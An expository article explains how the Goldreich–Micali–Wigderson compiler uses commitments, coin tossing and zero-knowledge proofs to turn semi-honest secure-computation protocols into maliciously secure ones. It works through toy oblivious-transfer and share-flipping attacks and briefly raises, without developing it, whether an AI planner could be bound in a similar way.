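# Compiling semi-honest protocols into maliciously secure ones with zero-knowledge proofs, and whether an AI planner could be bound in the same way

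## Semi-honest and malicious parties, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure computation is the branch of cryptography that lets people who distrust one another compute a joint result from private data without handing the data over. One of its central tools is the GMW compiler, which Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published in 1987. It turns a protocol that is safe only while everyone obeys it into one that stays safe when some participants cheat. Each participant has to prove that every message it sends is the one the rules prescribe, and the proofs reveal nothing else. Whoever runs an AI planner, a system that proposes plans for others to review and carry out, could similarly be required to prove that each plan came from an approved procedure. Whether that would give comparable protection depends on the assumptions behind the cryptographic result, which are set out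 in a handful of definitions from the 1980s.

Suppose Alice and Bob are each considering a merger of their two firms. Each has a private answer, yes or no, and neither wants to reveal a yes if the other's answer is no. They want to learn only whether both answers are yes. If yes is 1 and no is 0, the result is the logical AND of their two private bits. When Alice's bit is 1, the result reveals Bob's bit, which no protocol can prevent. When her bit is 0, the result is always 0, and she should learn nothing about Bob's bit. *How to Play Any Mental Game*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, uses this same function to explain two-party computation. It then combines AND and NOT gates into circuits, which can compute any function on inputs of bounded length.

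The problem is trivial if both parties trust a mediator. Each privately gives the mediator an answer, and the mediator announces the result. Secure computation aims to do the same without the mediator.

### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A protocol is a set of rules that determine each party's next message from its input, its random bits and the messages it has received so far. A party's random tape is all the random bits it uses in one run.

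A semi-honest party, also called "honest-but-curious" or "passive", follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. In 1987 Goldreich and his co-authors presented this as a new notion and illustrated it with an election in which a passive adversary respects the majority's decision and leaves the tally alone, but wants to find out who voted for whom. Such a party runs another program of its own "on the side" while correctly running the prescribed one. A malicious party can replace the prescribed program with any efficient program and send any messages it likes, so it threatens the correctness of the result as well as the privacy of the inputs.

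The semi-honest model is weaker than people tend to expect. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on these definitions, points out that a party who merely chooses its random tape non-randomly has already left the model, and may be able to break the protocol completely. He sees some use for protocols that are secure only in this sense, for instance between parties who basically trust each other but want to be sure that no record of their data ends up elsewhere. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) calls the model unrealistic, because nobody has reason to expect an attacker to obey instructions. The model's main merit is that it makes protocols easier to design, since the designer knows exactly what the adversary will do during the run and can leave enforcing obedience for later.

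### A trusted third party as the yardstick

Cryptographers define privacy by comparing two worlds. In the ideal world, a trusted third party takes Alice's and Bob's inputs, computes the result and hands it back, and Alice is allowed to learn whatever she can work out from that. In the real world, there is only the protocol. The protocol is secure if Alice can learn no more in the real world than in the ideal one. The comparison is needed because Alice may know Bob well enough to have a fair guess at his bit before they start, which makes it hard to define privacy as her learning nothing about it.

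To show this for a semi-honest Alice, one has to construct a simulator. This algorithm takes her input and output, which are all she would have in the ideal world, and produces a fake of her whole view of a real run: her input, her random tape and every message she received. Any polynomial-time test must accept the fake and a real view with probabilities that differ only negligibly. This means that, for every polynomial p, the difference is below 1/p(n) once the security parameter n (roughly, the key length) is large enough.

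The merger shows why this captures privacy. When Alice's bit is 0, her output is also 0, so the simulator is given only those two zeros and not Bob's bit. If its simulated messages are indistinguishable from the real ones both when Bob's bit is 0 and when it is 1, then the real messages in those two cases must look alike to Alice, and she cannot learn his bit from them.

A malicious Alice may not use the input she was supposed to use, and she might make Bob's output wrong, so the comparison has to cover both parties' outputs together. For every efficient cheating strategy in the real protocol, there must be an efficient simulator in the ideal world that achieves the same joint result. The simulator can only send the trusted party some input in Alice's place, see her output, and perhaps abort. It therefore has to work out what input the cheater is effectively using, and then keep the fake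 messages consistent with the output that this input produces.

Heath (2025) concludes in *Malicious Security and the GMW Compiler* that an effect a cheater could also have achieved in the ideal world does not count as an attack. For example, Alice can say yes when she means no, just to find out what Bob wants. A trusted mediator could not stop her, and Goldreich (1998) accepts this as unavoidable in *Secure Multi-Party Computation*. However, she cannot make her input depend on Bob's. In Lindell's example of a sealed-bid auction, a cheater should have no way to bid exactly one dollar more than an honest bidder.

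A cheater can also always stop early. In a two-party protocol, it can do this even after getting its own result and before the other side has one, so the cheater in the two-party ideal world has the same option. The guarantees hold only against adversaries with bounded computing power. Barak and colleagues note that someone who breaks the underlying cryptography many years later may therefore still learn the secrets.

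### Commitments

A commitment is a digital version of a sealed envelope. Alice takes a value x and a fresh random string r, computes c = Com(x; r) and sends c to Bob. Later she can open the commitment by revealing x and r, which Bob checks by recomputing c.

The scheme needs two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that commitments to different values are computationally indistinguishable, so Bob cannot efficiently learn anything about x from c. Binding means that Alice cannot open c to any other value. In the perfectly binding schemes that Lindell uses, no string c is a commitment to two different values under any randomness, so unlimited computing power would not help Alice. Hiding in such a scheme can only be computational, because a Bob with unlimited computing power could try every x and every r until one pair gave c.

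Heath illustrates both properties with a coin toss. If Alice and Bob each announced a bit and took the exclusive-or as their coin, whoever spoke last would decide the outcome. Instead, Alice first commits to a random bit a, Bob replies with his bit b in the open, and Alice then opens her commitment. The coin is a ⊕ b. The commitment hides a, so Bob cannot choose b to match it, and it binds Alice, so she cannot change a after seeing b. She can still stop early by refusing to open the commitment if she sees that the coin has gone against her.

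### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The secret data that make the statement true are called the witness. Barak and colleagues give the example of the number 1,013,883,390,263,903, which is 32,722,259 × 30,984,517. Anyone who knows these factors can show that the number has a factor ending in 7 by writing them down. A zero-knowledge proof would establish the same fact while keeping the factors secret.

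The definition has three parts. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no cheating prover can get the verifier to accept with more than negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that for every efficient verifier, including a malicious one, a simulator given only the true statement can produce a fake of everything the verifier sees.

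Soundness in this form concerns only whether a witness exists, and sometimes that is too little. Anyone can quickly check that the number above is composite, so proving that it has factors adds nothing, but proving that the prover knows them would. The same problem arises with commitments. Every properly formed commitment has an opening, so if Alice copied Bob's commitment and passed it off as her own, her claim that an opening exists would be true, and plain soundness protects only against false claims. A proof of knowledge is stronger because it requires an efficient procedure that can extract the witness from any prover who convinces the verifier, usually by running that prover several times from the same point with different questions. A prover who does not know the witness therefore fails to convince the verifier.

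The classic example uses graph colouring. A graph is a set of points and edges, where each edge joins two points. A three-colouring gives every point one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. A colouring of a large graph may be very hard to find but is easy to check. A prover who has a colouring can convince a verifier of this as follows.

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random (all the red points become blue, say, and so on) and commits to the new colour of each point separately.
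2. The verifier picks an edge at random.
3. The prover opens the two commitments at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier checks that the openings are valid and that they show two different colours out of the permitted three.

If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one edge fails the check whatever the prover commits to, and binding prevents the prover from changing the colours once the verifier has chosen an edge. If the graph has E edges, the verifier picks a bad one with probability at least 1/E. With 1,000 edges, a cheating prover may therefore pass a single round 99.9 per cent of the time. But the chance of passing E × k rounds, each with fresh randomness, is at most (1 − 1/E)^(E·k), which is less than e^(−k). For 1,000 edges and k = 20, that means 20,000 rounds and a chance of about two in a billion. Lindell sets k to the number of points in the graph, so that the error is negligible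 in the size of the statement.

Intuitively, the colouring stays secret because the verifier sees only two different random colours in each round. The colours must be shuffled anew each time, since with fixed colours the verifier could piece together the whole colouring edge by edge. Lindell warns that this intuition is not a proof, which requires constructing a simulator. His simulator guesses which edge the verifier will ask about, commits to two different random colours at its ends and to zeros everywhere else, and then runs the verifier. If the guess was right, it opens the two commitments. Otherwise, it rewinds the verifier to the start of the round, much as one restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, and tries again. On average this takes about E attempts per round. The result looks like a real conversation because the commitments' hiding property conceals the zeros and the failed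 attempts are left out.

A cheating prover cannot use the same trick, because a real prover cannot rewind a real verifier. The rounds run one after another because the simulator has to rewind. If the prover sent all the commitments at once, the simulator would have to guess thousands of edges in a single try. The parallel version is not zero-knowledge against malicious verifiers, at least for simulators that use the verifier only as a black box.

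### Proving that a message follows the rules

Three-colouring matters to Alice and Bob because it is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every true statement has a reasonably short witness that anyone can check in polynomial time. Because three-colouring is NP-complete, any NP statement can be mechanically translated into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. The translation also turns a witness for the statement into a colouring of the graph. So the prover and the verifier both compute the graph, the prover computes the colouring, and they run the protocol above. The protocol for three-colouring therefore provides zero-knowledge proofs for everything in NP. Goldreich and colleagues remarked that researchers had mostly used NP-completeness to argue that problems are hard, whereas here it became a tool for building things.

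"I followed the protocol" is such a statement. Say that Alice has input x and random tape r and has received messages m₁, …, mₜ. The protocol contains a public rule Π, and her next message should be

m = Π(x, r, m₁, …, mₜ).

Alice could convince Bob by showing him x and r and letting him recompute m, but she would lose all her privacy. She can instead prove in zero knowledge that her message is correct, because the claim "there exist an x and an r for which this equation holds" is in NP. The witness is her input x and her random tape r, and checking it takes one application of Π, which is fast because the parties have to be able to run Π themselves.

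That claim alone is too weak, because Alice could use a different x for each message or choose an r that suits her. The compiler therefore first has each party commit to one input and to random bits it cannot choose, and every later proof refers to the committed values.

### From Yao to the 1987 theorem

According to Barak and colleagues, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined zero-knowledge proofs in 1982, but their paper was not accepted until three years later. They had such proofs only for particular problems, and it was unclear whether the idea was more than a curiosity. Andrew Yao, meanwhile, found a way for two semi-honest parties to compute any function of their inputs, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, under standard cryptographic assumptions, and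 included the phrase "a methodology of cryptographic protocol design" in their paper's title. Their 1987 paper applied this methodology. It rebuilt Yao's two-party method on any trapdoor permutation (a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret key), extended it to any number of semi-honest parties, and then used zero-knowledge proofs to hold malicious parties to the same rules. They called the result a completeness theorem because it solves every problem of this kind at once, provided that more than half of the parties are honest. Two parties have no honest majority if one of them may be cheating. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, a summary by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, states that the theorem holds in this case if dishonest players may suspend the execution. The 1987 text was an extended abstract that left the proof for malicious parties to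 a final version. More than ten years later, Goldreich observed that full proofs of these basic results were still not available, and wrote his manuscript to supply them.

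## How a cheating party breaks a semi-honest protocol

Goldreich and colleagues first built protocols for semi-honest parties and pointed out that these protocols are easy to break. Their basic building block is oblivious transfer, in which Alice, the sender, holds two bits, s₀ and s₁, and Bob, the receiver, gets whichever one he chooses. Bob must learn nothing about the other bit, and Alice must not learn which one he chose. In the 1987 version, Bob can read both bits by applying a public function one extra time, and Alice cannot detect it.

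### Reading both bits in an oblivious transfer

The protocol uses a trapdoor permutation f, which maps a set of numbers one-to-one onto itself. Only Alice has the trapdoor, a secret key for recovering the preimage x from f(x). The protocol also needs a mask bit B(x) that is easy to compute from x, but that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) noticeably better than chance.

To illustrate the steps with a small version of the RSA function, let f(x) = x³ mod 33, the remainder when x³ is divided by 33. Alice's trapdoor is the exponent 7, because raising f(x) to the seventh power modulo 33 gives x for every x from 0 to 32. Let B(x) be 1 if x is odd and 0 if x is even. Anyone can invert this f by trying all 33 values, but that is infeasible with a real modulus, which has hundreds of digits.

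Say that s₀ = 1 and s₁ = 0, and that an honest Bob wants s₀.

1. Alice sends Bob the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps the 7 to herself.
2. Bob picks a random preimage, 5, and computes f(5) = 125 mod 33 = 26. He also picks a random number, 19, directly. He sends Alice the pair (26, 19). If he wanted s₁, he would put the number with the known preimage second.
3. Alice inverts both numbers and gets 5 and 13. Both are odd, so both mask bits are 1. She sends back s₀ ⊕ 1 = 0 and s₁ ⊕ 1 = 1.
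4. Bob knows that the first preimage is 5, so he removes the first mask and gets 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, which is s₀. He does not know that 19 comes from 13, so he cannot remove the second mask.

A cheating Bob changes only step 2. He picks a second preimage, 2, and sends f(2) = 8 instead of drawing 19. Alice inverts (26, 8) to 5 and 2, whose mask bits are 1 and 0, and replies with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and 0 ⊕ 0 = 0. Bob knows both mask bits, so he recovers s₀ = 1 and s₁ = 0.

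Alice cannot tell the two runs apart, even with unlimited computing power. Since f is one-to-one, cubing a uniformly random number gives another uniformly random number, so whether Bob is honest or cheating, he sends each of the 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible pairs with the same probability. An honest Bob needs this property, because otherwise Alice could work out which number he had computed and so which bit he wanted. But it also hides cheating, and Alice cannot ask Bob how he got his numbers, because the answer would reveal his choice.

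The security proof for a semi-honest Bob fails at one step when Bob cheats. Goldreich's simulator must fake Alice's reply without knowing the bit that Bob did not choose, so it replaces that masked bit with a random one. An honest Bob cannot tell the difference, because he cannot guess the mask of a number whose preimage he does not know. A cheating Bob knows the preimage, so this argument does not apply to him.

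The argument is delicate even when Bob follows the protocol, because a semi-honest party may keep its random tape. If the standard way to draw a random number were to draw some x and output f(x), Bob would have both preimages on his tape and could read both bits without breaking any rule. Goldreich added a note to his manuscript requiring that f be hard to invert even for someone who sees the random bits used to draw the number.

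The sender can also cheat by generating f dishonestly. The function may then not be a permutation, which lets her break the receiver's privacy, according to *Oblivious transfer from trapdoor permutations in minimal rounds* (2022). In the toy version, Alice could announce the exponent 5 instead of 3. Only 9 of the 33 numbers are fifth powers modulo 33. The number Bob computes is always a fifth power, but the number he draws at random is not in 24 cases out of 33. With the same choices as before, Bob would send 5⁵ mod 33 = 23 together with 19. Since 19 is not a fifth power, Alice learns that Bob wanted s₀.

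### Flipping a share

Oblivious transfer lets Alice and Bob evaluate a whole circuit on private inputs. They split the bit on every wire into two shares, one for each of them, whose exclusive-or is the bit. Either share alone is a random bit. To share an input, its owner draws a random bit, gives it to the other party and keeps the exclusive-or of that bit and the input. XOR and NOT gates then need no messages. At an XOR gate, each party takes the exclusive-or of its shares of the two input bits. At a NOT gate, one party flips its share and the other does nothing (Block, 2026, *CS 594* lecture slides).

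An AND gate is harder, because the product of two shared bits mixes Alice's shares with Bob's. Take the merger again, and let both of them say yes. Alice splits her 1 by keeping 0 and giving Bob 1. Bob splits his 1 by keeping 0 and giving Alice 1. For the two answers, in the order Alice's then Bob's, Alice now holds the shares 0 and 1, and Bob holds 1 and 0. Alice draws a random bit, here 1, as her own share of the result. She then works out which share Bob would need for each pair he might be holding:

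| Bob's two shares | Answers they imply (Alice, Bob) | AND | Bob's share of the result (AND ⊕ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | no, no | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes, yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | yes, no | 0 | 1 |

Bob fetches the third entry, the one for his own pair, by an oblivious transfer with four bits instead of two. It works the same way, except that he sends four numbers and knows the preimage of only one. He gets 0, so the two shares of the result are 1 and 0, and their exclusive-or is 1, the correct value.

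In a larger circuit, the parties would repeat this at each gate. At the end they have to combine their shares of the output. In the lecture slides for Brown University's *CSCI 1515 Applied Cryptography*, each party does this by just sending its share.

Bob can cheat again here. He waits for Alice's share, 1, combines it with his own 0 and learns that she wants the merger. Then he sends her a 1 instead of his 0. She computes 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and concludes that Bob said no.

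Alice cannot detect this. A share is a single bit, both values are legitimate, and everything she receives has exactly the same distribution as in a run with an honest Bob who said no. Bob's waiting also matters, because seeing the result first lets him flip his share only when it is safe. If Alice had said no, a flipped share would have given her a yes, which her own answer rules out, and she would have known that something was wrong.

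A trusted mediator would have prevented this. Bob can learn Alice's answer from the mediator only by saying yes himself, and the mediator then gives Alice the same result. He could stop the mediator before it answered her, but then she would get no result instead of a wrong one.

An honest party computes a NOT gate by flipping one share, so Bob has in effect added a NOT gate that Alice does not know about. He can also do this in the middle of a circuit, where it can expose Alice's private data. For example, a circuit might compare a password typed by Bob with one stored by Alice, then compute "match AND secret" to release her secret bit to him. If Bob types a wrong password, the match bit is 0, but he can flip his share of it to make it 1 and get the secret.

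Genkin, Ishai and colleagues (2015), in *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation*, found that in several simple protocols for semi-honest parties, anything a malicious party does has the same effect as flipping some set of wires in the circuit. These include variants of the 1987 protocol, but only if they use an ideal oblivious transfer, in which the receiver cannot read more than one entry.

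Without that condition, Bob can prepare all four numbers from preimages he knows and read the whole last column of the table, which is 1, 1, 0, 1. The entry where both implied answers are yes always differs from the other three. Here that entry is the 0, which belongs to the pair (1, 0), so Alice's own shares must be the opposite, 0 and 1. Bob combines her 0 with the 1 she gave him at the start and learns that she said yes. This works even when Bob's own answer is no, in which case he should learn nothing about hers.

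### Three kinds of deviation

A semi-honest protocol is deterministic once the inputs and random tapes are fixed, as noted in the Brown University slides. So a party that neither refuses to take part nor stops early can deviate from the rule for computing its messages, m = Π(x, r, m₁, …, mₜ), in three ways. It can replace its input x, use a tape r that is not random, or send a message other than the one Π gives. Goldreich lists the same three before presenting the compiler, which has one phase for each.

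**A party can send a message that the protocol does not prescribe.** Bob did this when he flipped his share. Given his input, his tape and Alice's messages, he should have sent 0, but he sent 1. Alice's exponent 5 is another example, because the honest procedure for generating f would not produce it. The lecture notes *CSCI 5440* (Chinese University of Hong Kong, 2020) give an even simpler example, in which Alice is supposed to send Bob f(x) = x, where x is 0 or 1, but sends 2. Bob has nothing to check it against, so he outputs a value that no input could have produced.

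**A random tape that is not random.** In the attack on oblivious transfer, Bob cheats by choosing his random tape. The pair (26, 8) is exactly what the protocol prescribes when the tape gives 5 as the preimage and 8 as the random number, and an honest Bob could have drawn that tape. The cheating Bob, however, picked 8 because he already knew its preimage. If Alice asked only for a proof that *some* tape explains the message, he could truthfully give one, with 5 and 8 as the witness. The compiler therefore has to check Bob's messages and also make sure that he did not choose his own tape. Lindell's warning about parties who choose their random bits non-randomly refers to this danger.

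**A party can replace its input.** No protocol can prevent this, and neither could the mediator. If Bob means no but enters yes, he sends the same messages as he would if he meant yes, so Alice can't detect the replacement from them. Goldreich concludes that one cannot speak of the correct input within a protocol.

He allows one exception, which is that if the other parties can verify an input, a cheating party must either use the correct one or stay out. To deal with the problem, Goldreich and colleagues assumed that the parties had already announced encryptions of their inputs, and defined each party's input as whatever its encryption decrypts to. This prevents a party from changing its input later, but doesn't ensure that the input it encrypted was true.

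A protocol can still require, as in Lindell's auction, that the replacement input not depend on the other party's input. The circuit protocol does not meet this condition on its own. If Bob has read all four entries of the table, he knows Alice's answer and can still choose his own, using the third entry for yes or the fourth for no. The compiler prevents this by making him commit to an input, and prove that he knows what he committed to, before the first gate.

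## The three phases of the Goldreich–Micali–Wigderson compiler

The compiler turns the code of a semi-honest protocol Π into that of a new protocol in which a party must either behave semi-honestly or get caught. The rewriting is mechanical, takes polynomial time, and does not depend on what Π computes. In the two-party version that Goldreich wrote out in full, Alice and Bob first commit to their inputs, then jointly generate a random tape for each of them, and finally run Π with a proof attached to every message. A party that receives a bad proof stops and outputs a failure symbol. If both parties are honest, they get the same results as from Π.

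The same rules apply to Alice and Bob, so we only need to consider the case where Bob tries to cheat and Alice checks him.

### Committing to the input

For each bit of his input, Bob picks fresh random bits, uses them to commit to the input bit and sends Alice the commitment. He then proves in zero knowledge that he knows an opening. Alice now holds a string that determines Bob's input without revealing it to her. Bob can pick the randomness himself because a perfectly binding commitment stays binding whatever randomness he uses, so a bad choice could only expose his own input.

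Without the proof, Bob could send strings that are not commitments to anything, or copy Alice's commitments and so enter her input as his own. The security argument also relies on the proof, because the simulator extracts the cheater's input from it.

To see what this phase prevents, suppose that Alice has a tiny database with two one-bit entries, s₀ and s₁, and that Bob may look up one of them. His input y says which. The circuit for this is

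(¬y ∧ s₀) ⊕ (y ∧ s₁).

The circuit has two AND gates, and Bob's message at each depends on y. Without the input commitments, but with the rest of the compiler in place, Bob can behave as if y were 0 at the first gate and 1 at the second. Each message is correct for *some* input, so he can truthfully prove both. The first gate then gives s₀ and the second gives s₁, so Bob learns s₀ ⊕ s₁, which tells him whether the two entries differ. A trusted mediator would have told him one entry or the other, but never their XOR. If Bob has committed to y, both proofs refer to the same value, so one of them must fail.

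### Generating the random tape

The second phase gives Bob a random tape that he could not choose. It builds on the coin toss with commitments. Bob now commits to a random bit σ, Alice replies with σ′, and the coin is σ ⊕ σ′. If Alice sends nonsense or nothing, Bob treats this as a bit, so only he can stop the toss.

The proof that this coin is as good as a trusted party's requires a simulator that can produce a conversation ending in the coin the trusted party has already tossed. Against a cheating Alice, the simulator in Heath's lecture notes commits to a random σ and waits for her reply. If the exclusive-or does not match the trusted party's coin, it rewinds her and tries a fresh σ. About half of the attempts succeed, because Alice cannot tell a commitment to 0 from a commitment to 1, so she cannot make her reply depend on σ. The simulator gives up after a fixed number of attempts, but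 the chance that it reaches that limit is negligible.

Against a cheating Bob, the simulator receives his commitment and then tries both possible replies. If Bob opens the commitment each time, the simulator knows σ and can send the reply that leads to the trusted party's coin. If Bob opens it after one reply but refuses after the other, the simulator stops the trusted party whenever the coin requires the reply that Bob refuses. This happens half the time, as in a real toss.

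A tape made of such coins would be random, but Alice would know every bit of it. In the oblivious transfer with f(x) = x³ mod 33, Bob got the numbers 5 and 19 from his tape and sent Alice (26, 19). If Alice knew the tape, she would see that he had cubed the first number and therefore wanted s₀.

Goldreich therefore augments the toss so that only Bob learns the coin, while Alice gets a commitment to it. Alice and Bob follow these steps for each bit of Bob's tape, where n is the number of random bits used in one commitment.

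1. Bob commits to a random bit σ₀ and proves that he knows the opening. Alice replies with a bit σ₀′. Bob computes b₀ = σ₀ ⊕ σ₀′ and opens nothing.
2. They repeat this n times, which gives Bob n more bits, b₁, …, bₙ.
3. Bob takes b₀ as his tape bit and uses the other bits as the randomness for a new commitment, c = Com(b₀; b₁…bₙ), which he sends to Alice.
4. He proves in zero knowledge that he formed c in this way. The claim is that his n + 1 earlier commitments have openings that, combined with Alice's replies, give exactly c.

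With n = 128, each tape bit takes 129 tosses. Alice then holds an ordinary commitment to a bit that neither of them could choose, and Bob holds the opening, which he needs for the proofs in the next phase.

In the plain toss, the simulator learned σ when Bob opened his commitment. Here Bob never opens it, so the simulator extracts σ from his proof of knowledge in step 1 and then picks the reply that gives the coin it needs.

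Without this phase, Bob could again pick the number 8 because he knows its preimage, and everything he proved in the third phase would still be true. He also cannot choose his input to suit his tape, because he has to commit to the input before he gets the tape. If he dislikes the tape, he can only abort, which ends the whole run.

### Proving every message

Alice and Bob can now run Π itself. Whenever Bob sends a message m, he proves in zero knowledge that

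∃ x, r, ρ, ω : cₓ = Com(x; ρ) and cᵣ = Com(r; ω) and m = Π(x, r, m₁, …, mₜ).

In words, there are an input x, a random tape r and random strings ρ and ω such that Bob's commitments open to x and r using ρ and ω, and m is the message that Π prescribes given x, r and the messages Bob has received so far.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Π | the rule for computing the next message | both |
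| m | the message that Bob has just sent | both |
| m₁, …, mₜ | the messages that Bob has received from Alice so far | both |
| cₓ | Bob's commitments to his input, from the first phase | both |
| cᵣ | the commitments to Bob's tape, from the second phase | both |
| x, r | Bob's input and his random tape | Bob |
| ρ, ω | the randomness inside cₓ and cᵣ | Bob |

The last two rows make up the witness. Alice fills in everything else from her own records, so Bob cannot misquote what she sent him or swap one of his commitments for another.

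This phase needs only an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, although the first two needed proofs of knowledge. An ordinary proof is enough because the commitments are perfectly binding, so only one x and one r can fit cₓ and cᵣ. Any witness must therefore contain Bob's actual input and tape, and only one message m makes the statement true. If the commitment scheme only made a second opening hard to find, one might still exist, and proving that some x and r fit would then establish very little.

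Without these proofs, Bob could again flip his share of the merger result from 0 to 1, because nothing would tie his message to his commitments. In the compiled protocol, his input, his tape and Alice's earlier messages determine that his share is 0, so to send a 1 he would have to prove a false statement.

### The oblivious transfer after compilation

In the first phase of the toy oblivious transfer, Bob commits to his choice, s₀. In the second, he receives a tape, which the prescribed method for drawing numbers turns into 5 and 19. Alice sends him the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and he answers with (26, 19).

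Bob must now prove to Alice that the commitments she holds contain a choice and a random tape that produce the pair he has just sent. The pair must be the result of drawing two numbers from the tape by the prescribed method, cubing the chosen one modulo 33 and leaving the other unchanged.

Before compilation, Alice had to accept any of the 1,089 possible pairs. With this tape, only two pairs follow the rules: (26, 19) if Bob wants s₀, and (5, 28) if he wants s₁. Since he has committed to his choice, he can prove only one of them. The pair (26, 8) would need a tape that gives 8 as the second number, and his does not. Alice still cannot tell which number he cubed, because the proof reveals neither the choice nor the tape.

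Alice also has to prove that her messages follow the protocol. Her first proof shows that she obtained the modulus and the exponent by running the prescribed key generation on her committed tape, so she can no longer announce the exponent 5 to find out what Bob wants. Her second proof shows that she computed the two masked bits from the s₀ and s₁ she committed to, using the correct preimages of Bob's numbers. Neither statement includes her trapdoor, because she derives it from the tape, which stays hidden in the witness.

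The compiler makes Bob follow Π, but it does not make Π more secure against someone who follows it. Bob can still read his own random tape, so the compiled protocol still needs Goldreich's extra condition that f be hard to invert even for someone who sees the random bits used to generate the number.

### More than two parties

With three or more parties, Bob must convince several others at once, and some of them may be cheating with him. Goldreich handles this case with two compilers, one applied on top of the other. The first tolerates any number of cheaters but lets any of them stop the run.

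With more than two parties, the compiler keeps the three phases, but the parties send every message over a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone. Suppose Carol joins the merger. If Bob had separate channels to Alice and Carol, he could commit to a yes with Alice and a no with Carol, then truthfully prove to each that his messages match the commitment she holds. A broadcast channel prevents this because Alice and Carol receive the same commitment.

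The statement Bob proves also refers to the messages he has received. Carol can check it only if she knows those messages, and she would not know one that Alice had sent him privately. The parties therefore change Π before compiling it so that every message is broadcast. Each party posts a public encryption key, and anyone with a private message for Bob posts it encrypted under his key. Encryption and decryption become part of Π, so the later proofs cover them too.

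Alice and Carol must also agree on whether a proof has failed, or one of them might stop while the other carries on. Goldreich uses proofs in which the verifier only posts random coins, like the choice of an edge in the three-colouring proof, and applies a public test at the end, so everyone who watched the exchange can check the result. A dishonest verifier cannot fake a rejection, because in these proof systems an honest prover with a true statement always passes.

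Bob repeats each proof with every other party as the verifier, so one honest party among them is enough to expose a false statement. A single verifier might be an accomplice who had told Bob the coin flips in advance.

Coin generation was harder to extend to many parties. In Goldreich's original many-party version, Bob commits to a bit, the others post their bits one after another, and the coin is the exclusive-or of them all. Lindell pointed out that this fails if Bob has an accomplice who posts last. Suppose Bob has committed to 1, Alice posts 0, and Bob and Carol want the coin to be 0. Carol knows Bob's bit, so she posts 1, and 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0. Goldreich added a correction to the manuscript that requires every party to commit to its bit and prove that it knows the opening before any party reveals its bit.

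Most networks connect computers in pairs and have no broadcast channel, so the parties have to imitate one. Goldreich does this with digital signatures, using authenticated Byzantine agreement. The sender signs its message and sends it to everyone. In each later round, an honest party that has received a value with a valid chain of signatures adds its own signature and forwards the value to all the others. With m parties, this goes on for m rounds. A value that reaches one honest party therefore reaches all of them. If they receive two different values signed by the same sender, they all know that the sender cheated and use a default value. Each run needs its own identifier inside the signed text so that a cheater can't reuse signatures from an earlier run.

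### Proofs that travel only between pairs

A compiler can also leave out the broadcast channel and have each party prove to each recipient separately that its messages follow the protocol. *On the Round Complexity of Randomized Byzantine Agreement* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2019) describes such a compiler for Byzantine agreement protocols. In these protocols, each party starts with a bit and all honest parties must end up with the same one. If all the honest parties start with the same bit, they must end up with that bit. A compiler for these protocols can hardly assume a broadcast channel, because parties run them to get everyone to agree on a value.

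In this compiler, a trusted setup replaces the coin-generation phase and gives each party a secret key for a verifiable random function. The function's outputs look random, but the key and the input determine them, and each output comes with a proof that anyone can check against a public key. In round r, party i must use the function's value on (i, r) as its coins, so it can't choose its coins or use different ones with different parties.

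The party then computes its message to each recipient, signs it and attaches a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, which is a single string rather than an exchange of messages. When Bob writes to Alice, he proves that his message results from some input bit, correct coins for this and all earlier rounds, and some incoming messages.

Alice has not seen the messages Carol sent to Bob, so they are now part of Bob's secret witness. Carol's signature prevents Bob from inventing messages from her if she is honest, but if she is his accomplice, she will sign anything he wants. Bob must therefore also prove that each message he received came with a valid proof of its own. That proof must also show that the messages its sender had received came with valid proofs, and so on back to the first round.

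Even with this recursion, the pairwise proofs do not force Bob to use one input. Each proof shows only that *some* input bit explains his message, so he can use 0 in his proof to Alice and 1 in his proof to Carol. Cohen and colleagues call such an adversary "locally consistent". The parties it controls can abort, and they can base their messages to different recipients on different inputs and on different messages from their accomplices. They cannot choose their coins or lie about what an honest party sent them.

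This freedom is enough to break any protocol that tries to agree on a bit in one round. Suppose Alice starts with 0, Carol starts with 1, and everyone sends their bit to the others. Bob sends a 0 to Alice and a 1 to Carol, each with a valid proof. Alice has two 0s and a 1. For all she can tell, Bob is honest and Carol is cheating. In that case both honest parties started with 0, so she has to output 0. Carol has a 0 and two 1s, and by the same reasoning she has to output 1. Over a broadcast channel, both would have received the same three bits and could have agreed by taking the majority.

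Cohen and colleagues prove a general form of this for protocols that never violate agreement or the condition on equal inputs. If at least a third of the parties are locally consistent cheaters and everyone's coins are public, the honest parties can never finish after one round. With secret coins, they finish with probability at most 2^(t−n), where t of the n parties cheat. For 10 cheaters among 30 parties, this bound is about one in a million. The attack becomes harder in a second round, because Alice and Carol can then compare what Bob sent them and ignore him. Signatures and extra rounds can therefore restore the consistency that separate proofs lack. Goldreich's imitation of a broadcast channel also works this way.

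Cohen and colleagues also have a more efficient version for protocols in which the parties publish their coins and have no other secrets. Instead of a zero-knowledge proof, Bob attaches all the messages he received in the previous round, and Alice checks the signatures and recomputes his message herself. This version has the same gap, because Bob can still use a different input in his messages to Carol.

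### Finishing when someone aborts

Under Goldreich's first many-party compiler, one cheater can deprive everyone else of a result by ceasing to send messages. The second compiler prevents this if more than half of the parties are honest. It takes the protocol that the first one produced and has each party split its input and random tape into pieces and give them to the others, so that only a majority can put them together.

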